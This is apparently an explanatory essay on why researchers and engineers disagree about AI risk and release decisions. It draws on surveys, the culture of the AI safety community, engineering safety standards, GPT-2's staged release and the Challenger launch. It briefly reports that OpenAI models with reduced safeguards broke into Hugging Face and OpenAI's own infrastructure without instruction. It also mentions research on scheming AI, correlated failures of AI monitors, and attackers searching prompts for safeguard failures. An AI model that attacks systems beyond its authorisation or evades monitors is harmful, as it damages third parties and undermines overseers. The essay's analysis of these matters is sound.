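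The difference in information may grow. Of the 20 people in Field and colleagues' study who clearly addressed the question, ten expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government. (This breakdown does not match the abstract, in which 17 of 25 expected such systems to be increasingly reserved for internal use.) Those who expected internal use thought labs would not want to help competitors or spend scarce computing power on customers. Those who expected release pointed to investors and the need for revenue. If labs do keep these models internal, academics will have to judge the most capable systems without being able to use them.

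The participants also disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. A forecasting researcher said that a more concrete limit is easier to apply but measures the danger less well. One lab researcher expected any limit chosen now to look silly later. Some of the sceptics preferred requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

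Geography may matter as well as employer. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there generally think an intelligence explosion is years away, and that Chinese companies care more about applications. But in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did. The survey is stronger evidence than one professor's impression, although many of those respondents may have worked outside Asia.

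### The memory of the AI winters

Academics have a historical reason to distrust predictions about powerful AI. During the "AI winters", the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. Conitzer writes that academics responded by valuing rigorous current results over predictions about the future. He recalls a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, where the three main groups were people from the technology industry, academics and futurists. A woman sat down beside him and immediately asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen, which was the kind of speculation that academics like him were averse to.

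This is one person's recollection, but participants in the 25 interviews gave a similar explanation. The habit probably protected academics from repeating old mistakes, but it could also make them slow to notice when AI really had changed. Conitzer points out that AI methods used to work worse than researchers hoped in the complexity of the real world, and that some have recently worked much better than expected. A professor who remembers the earlier disappointments and an engineer who has seen only the recent successes can both learn correctly from experience and still expect different things from the next model.

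In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and found the old groups harder to tell apart. Academics were still somewhat more cautious about the future, but AI could already do so much that they no longer had to speculate to see why people were worried.

His working group at the event tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. One member could not imagine a reasonable list and declined to take part. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security flaws to ensuring the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

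Conitzer thinks people's conditions for accepting the risk varied so much because they were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a more powerful version of today's AI, which mostly acts through computers. Others pictured AI that builds and runs its own factories, or AI whose reasoning people could not follow at all. Better cybersecurity might protect adequately against the first of these but would do little about the last. People at the event disagreed about what would make the risk acceptable even though they shared a community and most already opposed recursive self-improvement.

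### How the AI safety community forms its views

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with shared values and methods. The groups drew on effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The paper examines four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

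One hypothetical example is a student interested in the ethics of technology who joins a university group. The student reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of advanced AI, and follows debates on the community's forums. These experiences persuade the student to work on reducing AI risk, and the student takes a job building language models at a technology company. Selection and socialisation are hard to separate here, because an existing interest led the student to the group, the group changed the student's views, and those views led to the job. A survey of the company's staff would record the engineer's worry about AI but not how it developed.

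Many of these stages share a funder. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, lists MATS, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, university groups and FAR.AI's events among the projects the funder has supported. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, though Transformer criticises the community for being closed to outsiders.

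A safety researcher whose next grant depends on a donor worried about existential risk may have something to lose by deciding that the risk is small, though none of this shows that the funder tells researchers what to conclude. The same donors also support some of the research on why experts disagree, including the 25 interviews (through MATS) and the long debate between sceptics and concerned participants.

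Personal trust matters too. The AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting a team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues' study as evidence that reliance on trust and reputation could lead the community towards a single way of thinking. The paper uses this point to support its proposed code of research practice, which would require researchers to share their work so outsiders can check it.

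Expectations about the future also affect how safety researchers publish. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. Someone who expects AGI within two years may think formal publication is a waste of time. Believing that AI will advance very quickly can therefore reduce a researcher's exposure to the outside critics most likely to question that belief. Peer review in computer science has serious problems, and forums offer fast, detailed criticism, but mostly from people who chose to join them.

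A team quoted by Transformer warned that research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, could be distorted because concerned researchers from one small community might read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The team did not dismiss the risk of scheming, but compared the research with experiments 50 years ago in which researchers overestimated apes' ability to use language.

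Forecasting gives members of the AI safety community a common way to discuss events that have never happened. Some outsiders reject the method, including a superforecaster who dismissed Toby Ord's estimates. An engineer from the safety community could see a well-argued risk estimate of 10% as a reason to delay a release, while a colleague trained to expect data behind every percentage might not treat it as evidence.

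### Why machine-learning researchers were slow to engage

Some members of the safety community think other AI researchers ignored the dangers mainly for social reasons. One commenter on Rob Bensinger's *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* argued that technically skilled people are good at solving ethical problems but tend to let their social circle decide which ones matter. Others suggested that researchers were waiting for an unmistakable sign of danger, or did not want to be the first to look alarmed.

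Engineers may also disagree because they use "conservative" in different senses. Staking a decision on the prediction that AI will change little is not cautious, even though the prediction sounds cautious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared this in 2001 to planning a toll bridge. A conservative estimate of revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative design assumes ten times as much. An engineer who assumes AI will have little effect, as the revenue estimate assumes little traffic, would prepare for too little danger when deciding on a release.

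One reply from within the community, more sympathetic to the sceptics, was that many machine-learning researchers doubt that abstract arguments can establish much without data. They may give a 10% chance of catastrophe when asked for a number in a survey, but they do not seriously consider extinction as an outcome. If that is right, the percentages in the AI Impacts survey are little help in predicting how the same researchers would vote on a release.

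Most of these explanations assume that researchers should have been more worried and account for why they were not. Sceptical academics similarly assume that the labs are mistaken when they attribute the labs' beliefs to hype. Safety researchers also share some of the responsibility. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal and one of the three researchers behind the 25 interviews, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine-learning conferences. According to Transformer, they typically told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy. Naomi Saphra, who studies how models work internally, compared academics' suspicion of the community to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

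Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 and recorded how they responded to arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Nearly all had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. According to the "AI Risk Discussions" website, 83 of the transcripts are public. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This effect was much larger than the one Field found when he gave experts a few minutes' reading, but Gates had no comparison group, and people may overstate how much a conversation changed them. A lasting effect also doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers became more concerned about AI.

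Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred material written for their field, usually by other machine-learning researchers. They may have been judging the author as well as the argument, as Kahan's participants did with the fictional scientists. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, when far fewer people took powerful AI seriously, so they are better evidence of how researchers first responded to these arguments than of what they think now.

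### AI safety and AI ethics

The AI safety and AI ethics communities both warn against careless deployment, but they often disagree about what makes deployment careless. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), when a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to suspect that its developers gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers tend to ask whose interests the objective served and whether the system reproduces an existing injustice.

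Each side also criticises the other's priorities. Critics of AI safety argue that focusing on unlikely catastrophes draws attention and money away from harms that people already suffer, especially in marginalised groups, while critics of AI ethics argue that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. At a release review, an ethics researcher might therefore object to a system that has passed every test for dangerous abilities, and a product engineer might reply that they can't tell from the objection what to fix.

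Roytburg and Miller measured how often the AI safety and AI ethics communities work together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers about safety or ethics among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords and 9% both. They then mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, and found that 83.1% of the collaborations were within one community.

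By the same method, 51% of these authors were "mixed", with keywords from both fields in their work. But the published rates for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) produce exactly 83.1% overall if the calculation contains only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned each of them to one field. One keyword from the other field is enough to make an author mixed, so the 51% doesn't show that half of them do both kinds of work, but the 83.1% figure has no separate category for those who do.

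If people in two groups of roughly this size chose collaborators at random, about half of all collaborations would be between members of the same community, so 83.1% still suggests considerable separation. But part of the excess comes from the labeling method, because Roytburg and Miller label authors by their papers, and two people who always write together will get the same label whatever they think of the other community.

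The researchers' other measures show a smaller divide. The table compares the real network with versions in which they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the communities that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Pairs of safety and ethics authors linked by five steps or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% |

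Contact between the communities depends on a few people, as Roytburg and Miller conclude, but this is almost as true in the shuffled networks, so it is mainly a feature of how AI researchers collaborate. The third row is better evidence of a divide, though a modest one. The study may miss some of the most isolated researchers, because it leaves out preprints and forum posts, and some safety researchers rarely publish anywhere else.

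### What the two communities write about

The communities may overlap more in the subjects they study than in their members. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, chosen from nearly 2,800 found through database searches and references. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system unreliable. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the papers on existential risk. They argue that treating AI safety as mainly about extinction excludes many people who work on it, and could turn those who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

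The review shows that plenty of research on making AI safe has little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about the community that worries most about extinction, because it left out the forums where that community debates and covered only papers available by 1 November 2023. One search term, "robust", also favoured papers about noisy data, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh kept only papers that gave a need for safe AI as a motivation.

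The result also depends on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Under that definition, most ethics researchers would also be safety researchers, and much of the divide would be a matter of labels. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, however, that the definition conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field often talk.

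A larger follow-up, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from two specialist conferences, and the safety papers came from the earlier review and the websites of labs, institutes and individual researchers. Ethics papers most often dealt with discrimination and exclusion, and safety papers with badly specified or badly evaluated systems. Both communities also studied opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

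Ethics and safety researchers often had different reasons for studying the same problem. An ethics researcher might want a model to explain itself so that someone it denied a loan can appeal, while a safety researcher might want to detect hidden goals. The wording of their papers has become more similar over time, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of the recent change may come from AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike.

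Publication data cannot show what an individual thinks about risk, because people also choose research topics for reasons such as their training, their supervisor and the available money. Transformer quotes Saphra and a co-author, Sarah Wiegreffe, on why some language researchers took up mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. They said that students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. A researcher who studies biased hiring software may think extinction is more likely than a colleague who studies rogue AI does.

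Co-authors may also differ in how much risk they accept. Engineers A and C from the earlier example could have written a paper together about the failure rate they agree on, and they would still vote differently on the release.

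## Safety standards and release norms in different engineering fields

Two engineers can agree on how often a system fails but disagree on whether that rate is acceptable, because they learned different rules in earlier jobs. Aviation, heavy industry, web software and computer security each have written rules or guidance on how much failure is acceptable, and an AI company may employ people from any of these fields. These standards show what each field teaches, and therefore that engineers' earlier training could divide them over a release. They don't establish what engineers believe after they move to AI or how often their training causes such disagreements.

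### Aviation and one in a billion

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, sets a lower maximum probability for more severe kinds of failure.

| Severity | Typical effect on passengers | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
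| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The regulations call the last level "extremely improbable". Its limit of one in a billion flight hours began as a rough allocation. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion hours.

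A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would log 3 million hours a year. At the limit of one failure per billion flight hours, a single kind of failure would occur about once in 333 years, and 100 such kinds together would cause an accident about once every three years.

The FAA can reject a design even if its calculated probability of failure is low enough. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is, and the FAA will not accept a calculation if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The FAA applies probabilities only to hazards it calls "statistically controllable". It does not consider the probability of mistakes by crew or maintenance staff feasible to calculate. For some evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of probabilities, because too many different events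 can lead to an evacuation.

An aviation engineer expects a list of the ways a system can fail, and backups that fail independently. Both are hard to provide for a general-purpose AI model. People can ask it for almost anything, so nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong, and a second AI model may share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose two AI monitors check a model's answers, and each misses one in 1,000 dangerous answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a million. If the second monitor misses half of the dangerous answers that the first misses, both will miss one in 2,000.

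Some aircraft systems are too complex to test exhaustively, so the FAA lets manufacturers use "development assurance", in which they write down the requirements, check that these are complete and verify that the design meets them. They must do this more rigorously where a failure would be worse. This method is difficult to apply to a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes largely from training and engineers cannot trace each part of it to a written requirement.

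### Tolerable risk in British industry

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, but whoever creates it must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". HSE says the framework's principles have not changed and that it still relies on them.

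"Reasonably practicable" is a stricter standard than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under HSE's note for its inspectors, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a company can refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 100 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, and a new guard would halve that risk for 20 years. The guard would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths. HSE valued preventing one death at £1 million in 2001, so this benefit would be worth £100,000. If the guard cost £150,000, an ordinary comparison would reject it, but HSE would probably expect the company to install it.

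In the earlier example, the same rule would reverse Engineer A's decision to skip a test that costs 2 units and removes 1.25 units of expected loss. An engineer trained in British industrial safety could accept all of A's figures and still insist on the test, because 2 is not grossly more than 1.25.

This duty matters more than the numerical limits, which HSE says "rarely bite". Construction workers' risk of death in 1999–2000, for example, was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance of happening exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on industrial sites at Canvey Island, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so an AI engineer cannot simply adopt it. A guide to nuclear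 risk published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, says that other industries have also adopted the general approach but not exactly the same limits.

The British system also needs an identifiable "dutyholder", the person or organisation that creates the risk and is legally responsible for controlling it. The law mostly sets goals and leaves dutyholders to decide how to meet them. With general-purpose AI, one company may train a model, a second may build a product on it, and a customer may connect that product to a payment system, so each controls part of the risk. If the first company lets people download the model, it can no longer monitor the copies or switch them off. HSE is still developing its approach to AI with other regulators.

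### Error budgets in web software

Google's *Introduction* to its methods for running online services argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for "basically everything", with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes among the exceptions. Users cannot tell a service that works 99.999% of the time from a perfect one, because their own internet connections fail more often than the service does.

Google gives each service an "error budget", the amount of failure its reliability target allows. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows 43.2 minutes of failure, the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. Engineers can also count requests. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a 99.99% target can fail 250 of them. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers may keep releasing new versions while some of the budget remains. If the budget runs out, releases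 stop while engineers make the service more reliable.

Google doesn't want a service to exceed its reliability target by much, because the extra effort could have gone into new features. An engineer trained this way might see a long period without failures as a sign of too much caution. They would also expect to try a new version on a few users first and withdraw it if something went wrong.

Google introduced error budgets to address a dispute that resembles those over AI releases. Companies judged developers by how quickly they produced new features and operations staff by how reliably the service ran. Operations teams added reviews before each launch. Developers responded by making fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", so that less of their work needed review. A shared budget gave developers and operations staff a reason to care about both speed and reliability.

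Google attributes the original conflict to differences in background, incentives and information. Because it changed incentives and also began hiring software engineers to run its services, its account cannot show whether the change in incentives or in staff backgrounds mattered more. But the account suggests that managers can reduce a disagreement between professions without first settling who is right about the risk.

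The approach allows for differences between products and between failures. After buying YouTube in 2006, Google gave it a lower reliability target than its business software because YouTube was still changing quickly. Google would also treat a fault that showed one user's private contacts to another as more serious than a missing profile picture, and would consider shutting down the whole service while it fixed the fault.

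Some of Google's calculations leave out harm to people outside the company, as Engineer A does. In one example, a service earns $1 million, and raising its reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in $900 more, so Google would make the improvement only if it cost less than $900. That is reasonable when a failure only delays an advertisement.

Error budgets work best when engineers can detect a failure and reverse it. An AI model that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine has answered the request, so a system that counts only failed requests will record a success. Withdrawing the model prevents further bad advice but does not help someone who has already taken the medicine.

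### Attackers and disclosure in computer security

Security engineers assume that someone is looking for a system's weaknesses, so they put less trust in average failure rates. Suppose an AI model's safeguards fail on one prompt in a million, scattered at random. Most people would never encounter a failure. An attacker whose program tries a million different prompts would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and could then share that prompt.

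Security engineers usually handle dangerous information through coordinated disclosure, in which a person who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. The deadline puts pressure on the maker to fix the flaw, and publication lets other people learn from the mistake. A security engineer may therefore support a short period of secrecy but object if a company wants to keep a danger secret indefinitely.

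This practice works only if someone can fix the flaw. Developers of an AI model may block one harmful prompt and find that a slightly different one still works.

An AI agent can also become an attacker while engineers are testing it, which complicates the usual assumption that attackers come from outside. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their abilities fully, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

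Security engineers can also disagree about release while applying the same principles. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) judged that the company's Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI argues that such abilities give defenders a brief chance to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. One engineer might therefore want to release the model quickly, while another might want to restrict it to selected defenders because they expect it to reveal flaws faster than software makers can repair them.

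### One failure per million users

An AI product with 1.2 billion weekly users that seriously harmed one in a million of them each week would harm 1,200 people a week, or 62,400 a year. Someone who used it every week would face a risk of about 1 in 19,000 a year. The table compares this example with three of the standards, assuming each person uses the product for an hour a week.

| Standard | Limit | Rate in the example |
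|---|---|---|
| A 99.9% success rate, counted by weekly users | 1.2 million failures a week | 1,200 failures a week |
| HSE's limit for the public, if every failure is fatal | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 19,000 a year |
| The FAA's limit for one kind of catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per hour | 1 in a million per hour |

The product would easily meet the software target and fall just inside HSE's limit for an individual, but its failure rate would be 1,000 times the aviation limit. No regulator would accept 62,400 deaths a year just because each user's risk was below 1 in 10,000. HSE warns that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total society will not accept. Engineers who learned to count failed requests, individual risks or hours of operation can therefore reach different conclusions from the same data, even before they discuss the product's benefits.

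Ordinary testing might not reveal a failure that harms one in a million users each week. Testers who simulated 10,000 user-weeks of typical use would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. They would need about 3 million user-weeks without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. A company could collect that much data by releasing the product to 3 million people for a week, but if the rate were one in a million, it should expect to harm three of them. A web engineer might consider this a cautious first stage, while an aviation engineer might object to using customers to test whether the product is safe.

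### The staged release of GPT-2

Researchers and engineers argued publicly over several of these norms in 2019. On 14 February that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model and its training data and code. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI warned that people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam.

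Many machine-learning researchers objected when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, because the norm in their field was that anyone who announced a result should let others check it. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Hugh Zhang, writing in the online magazine *The Gradient*, argued that secrecy would not stop determined attackers. He thought people would be safer if they knew what the technology could do, just as they had learned to distrust photographs once they knew about Photoshop.

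OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It argued that waiting would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It also noted that researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to publish dangerous findings. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, had already published their own model of the same size.

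OpenAI reported in November that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of the delay could take this as proof that the danger had always been small, and supporters could reply that the delay had done little harm and might have helped. The outcome cannot settle the argument, because nobody knows what people would have done with the full model if it had been released in February.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 resembled the gradual rollout of web software, except that OpenAI could not withdraw a model after people had downloaded it. It also resembled the coordinated disclosure of security flaws, but no single company could fix the weakness, which was partly the public's willingness to believe false text. OpenAI used some of the time between releases to build a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's output, a rate it considered too low to rely on alone.

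OpenAI could always publish the model later, but every month of delay prevented independent researchers from studying it. Two engineers who expected the same amount of misuse could therefore disagree about releasing it, if one gave priority to reproducibility and the other to keeping the decision reversible.

### Safety engineering in machine-learning teams

Machine-learning teams can also borrow methods from older fields. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people in industry about how they managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. They also introduced the interviewees to two established methods and recorded their first reactions.

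In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work out how each part of a system or step of a process could fail and what the consequences would be. In system-theoretic process analysis, they start from the accidents they want to prevent. They map who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and users, and look for cases where giving an instruction, omitting it or giving it at the wrong time would be unsafe. The second method can therefore reveal dangers even when every component works as intended.

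Rismani and colleagues found that existing practices were disjointed and inconsistent, and concluded that either method could provide useful structure. They also found that the industry's fast pace would make the methods hard to adopt. This suggests that some teams skip a thorough analysis because of deadlines and habits, not necessarily because they have judged the risk to be small. But the interviews recorded what people thought of unfamiliar methods, so they cannot show whether using those methods would make products safer or change anyone's mind about a release.

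In a later study, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and different colleagues applied both methods to text-to-image AI systems. They found hazards in data preparation, in how development teams worked together and in how people used the product. An engineer who tested only the model would have missed many of these. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied system-theoretic process analysis to a published sketch of a safety case and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might overlook. Both studies show that specialists can use the methods on AI, but neither compared the safety of products developed with and without them.

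### Safety cases and paperwork

Safety cases can combine evidence from several engineering traditions. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why the platform is safe enough, and the regulator examines the argument. The format is attractive for AI because engineers can use other evidence where they don't have failure rates.

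Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training and said that matching aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges as models become more capable. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehavior. In November, OpenAI announced it had introduced safety cases alongside its reviews before each stage of deployment.

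A safety case still needs a standard for "safe enough". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability to be "sufficiently minimized" before the company deploys it. This phrase sets no numerical limit. Neither does "reasonably practicable", but British courts and inspectors have had decades to interpret that phrase. OpenAI's internal safety group recommends safeguards, its leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of its board oversees the decision, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy an outside regulator. Outside rules still have some influence on OpenAI's process, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on international standards for managing AI risk and on definitions in Californian and European law.

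Critics of safety cases worry that they can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Many of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

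Nancy Leveson, a system safety expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is concerned more generally that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. This resembles the experiments in which people who argued for one side of a sale came to believe their own biased valuations. An AI company could reduce the problem by asking a separate team to argue that the model is dangerous, with enough time and access to find out whether it is.

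Outsiders can check a company's reasoning only if they can read it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of the risk of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI may still have done the assessments, and in the same month it shelved a model that had failed to meet its standards. But without the documents, an engineer at another company cannot tell whether OpenAI had better evidence about its released models or was willing to accept more risk.

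## Disputes inside organisations over whether to go ahead

Even with written standards, somebody has to decide whether a particular system meets them. When people in one organisation have the same data and still disagree, different employers or different information are less likely to be the reason. The most thoroughly investigated case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The AI disputes of 2026 are harder to judge, because outsiders know about them mostly from company announcements and from employees who chose to speak.

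### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in each booster harden and seal more slowly in the cold. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past O-rings on that flight. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues recommended waiting until the joints were at least that warm.

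One of NASA's booster managers said the recommendation appalled him, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. They also pointed out that gas had leaked on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's staff asked for a few minutes to talk privately. During the break, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

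Lund changed his mind after his colleague asked him to think in a different role. He was an engineer, and nobody gave him new test results during the break, so neither his profession nor new data explains the change. NASA had also reversed the burden of proof. Boisjoly told the presidential commission on the accident that engineers normally had to show a launch was safe, but that night they had to prove it was unsafe. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". Much weaker pressures shifted people's judgements in the experiments that assigned roles at random.

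Better analysis might have helped the engineers. They based their case on launches that had damaged the O-rings and left out the rest. Damage had occurred on all four launches below 65°F but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated from the full record that the chance of catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13% at the launch temperature, compared with about 2% at 60°F. On those figures, waiting for 60°F would have removed more than four-fifths of the risk. Everyone in the discussion could have obtained the record, but nobody had analysed it this way.

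### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA to estimate the probability that a flight would destroy a shuttle. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher probabilities and managers the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one.

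Feynman later described asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers put it at about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that nobody could quantify it, then gave 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. Four people are too few to show a general pattern, but they wrote their first answers without hearing one another's.

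The shuttle's record before Challenger could not settle the disagreement. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was still a 79% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those flights. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

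Feynman was unsure whether the managers believed their figure. They might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect its funding, or they might have believed the figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers. A reader cannot tell which from a record of what they said.

### The normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan looked for the causes of the space shuttle disaster in the years before the launch. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule.

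The boosters' designers had expected no hot-gas damage to the O-rings. When an O-ring came back damaged from the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers and managers studied it and judged the risk acceptable, partly because each joint had a second O-ring. Damage recurred on later flights, and each time the shuttle returned safely, the engineers and managers became more willing to accept what they had once considered a departure from the design. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". Schedules and budgets encouraged it, and people elsewhere in NASA saw only summaries of the evidence.

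On this account, the engineers shared the culture that made the defect seem normal. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that a joint failure could kill a crew, but Thiokol continued to recommend launches. When its engineers objected in January 1986, they were asking NASA to reject a risk that both organisations had accepted for years.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, objected that Vaughan attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. His criticism fits the night before the launch well, when Thiokol's engineers objected and their managers overruled them. The commission's remark about a major customer also supports it. Vaughan's account better explains why the engineers had gone along with earlier flights, but it can make the managers' final choice look more inevitable than it was.

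### The July 2026 statement

Warnings from within the AI industry became more public after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. On 28 July, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatories the day after publication and over 1,300 by September.

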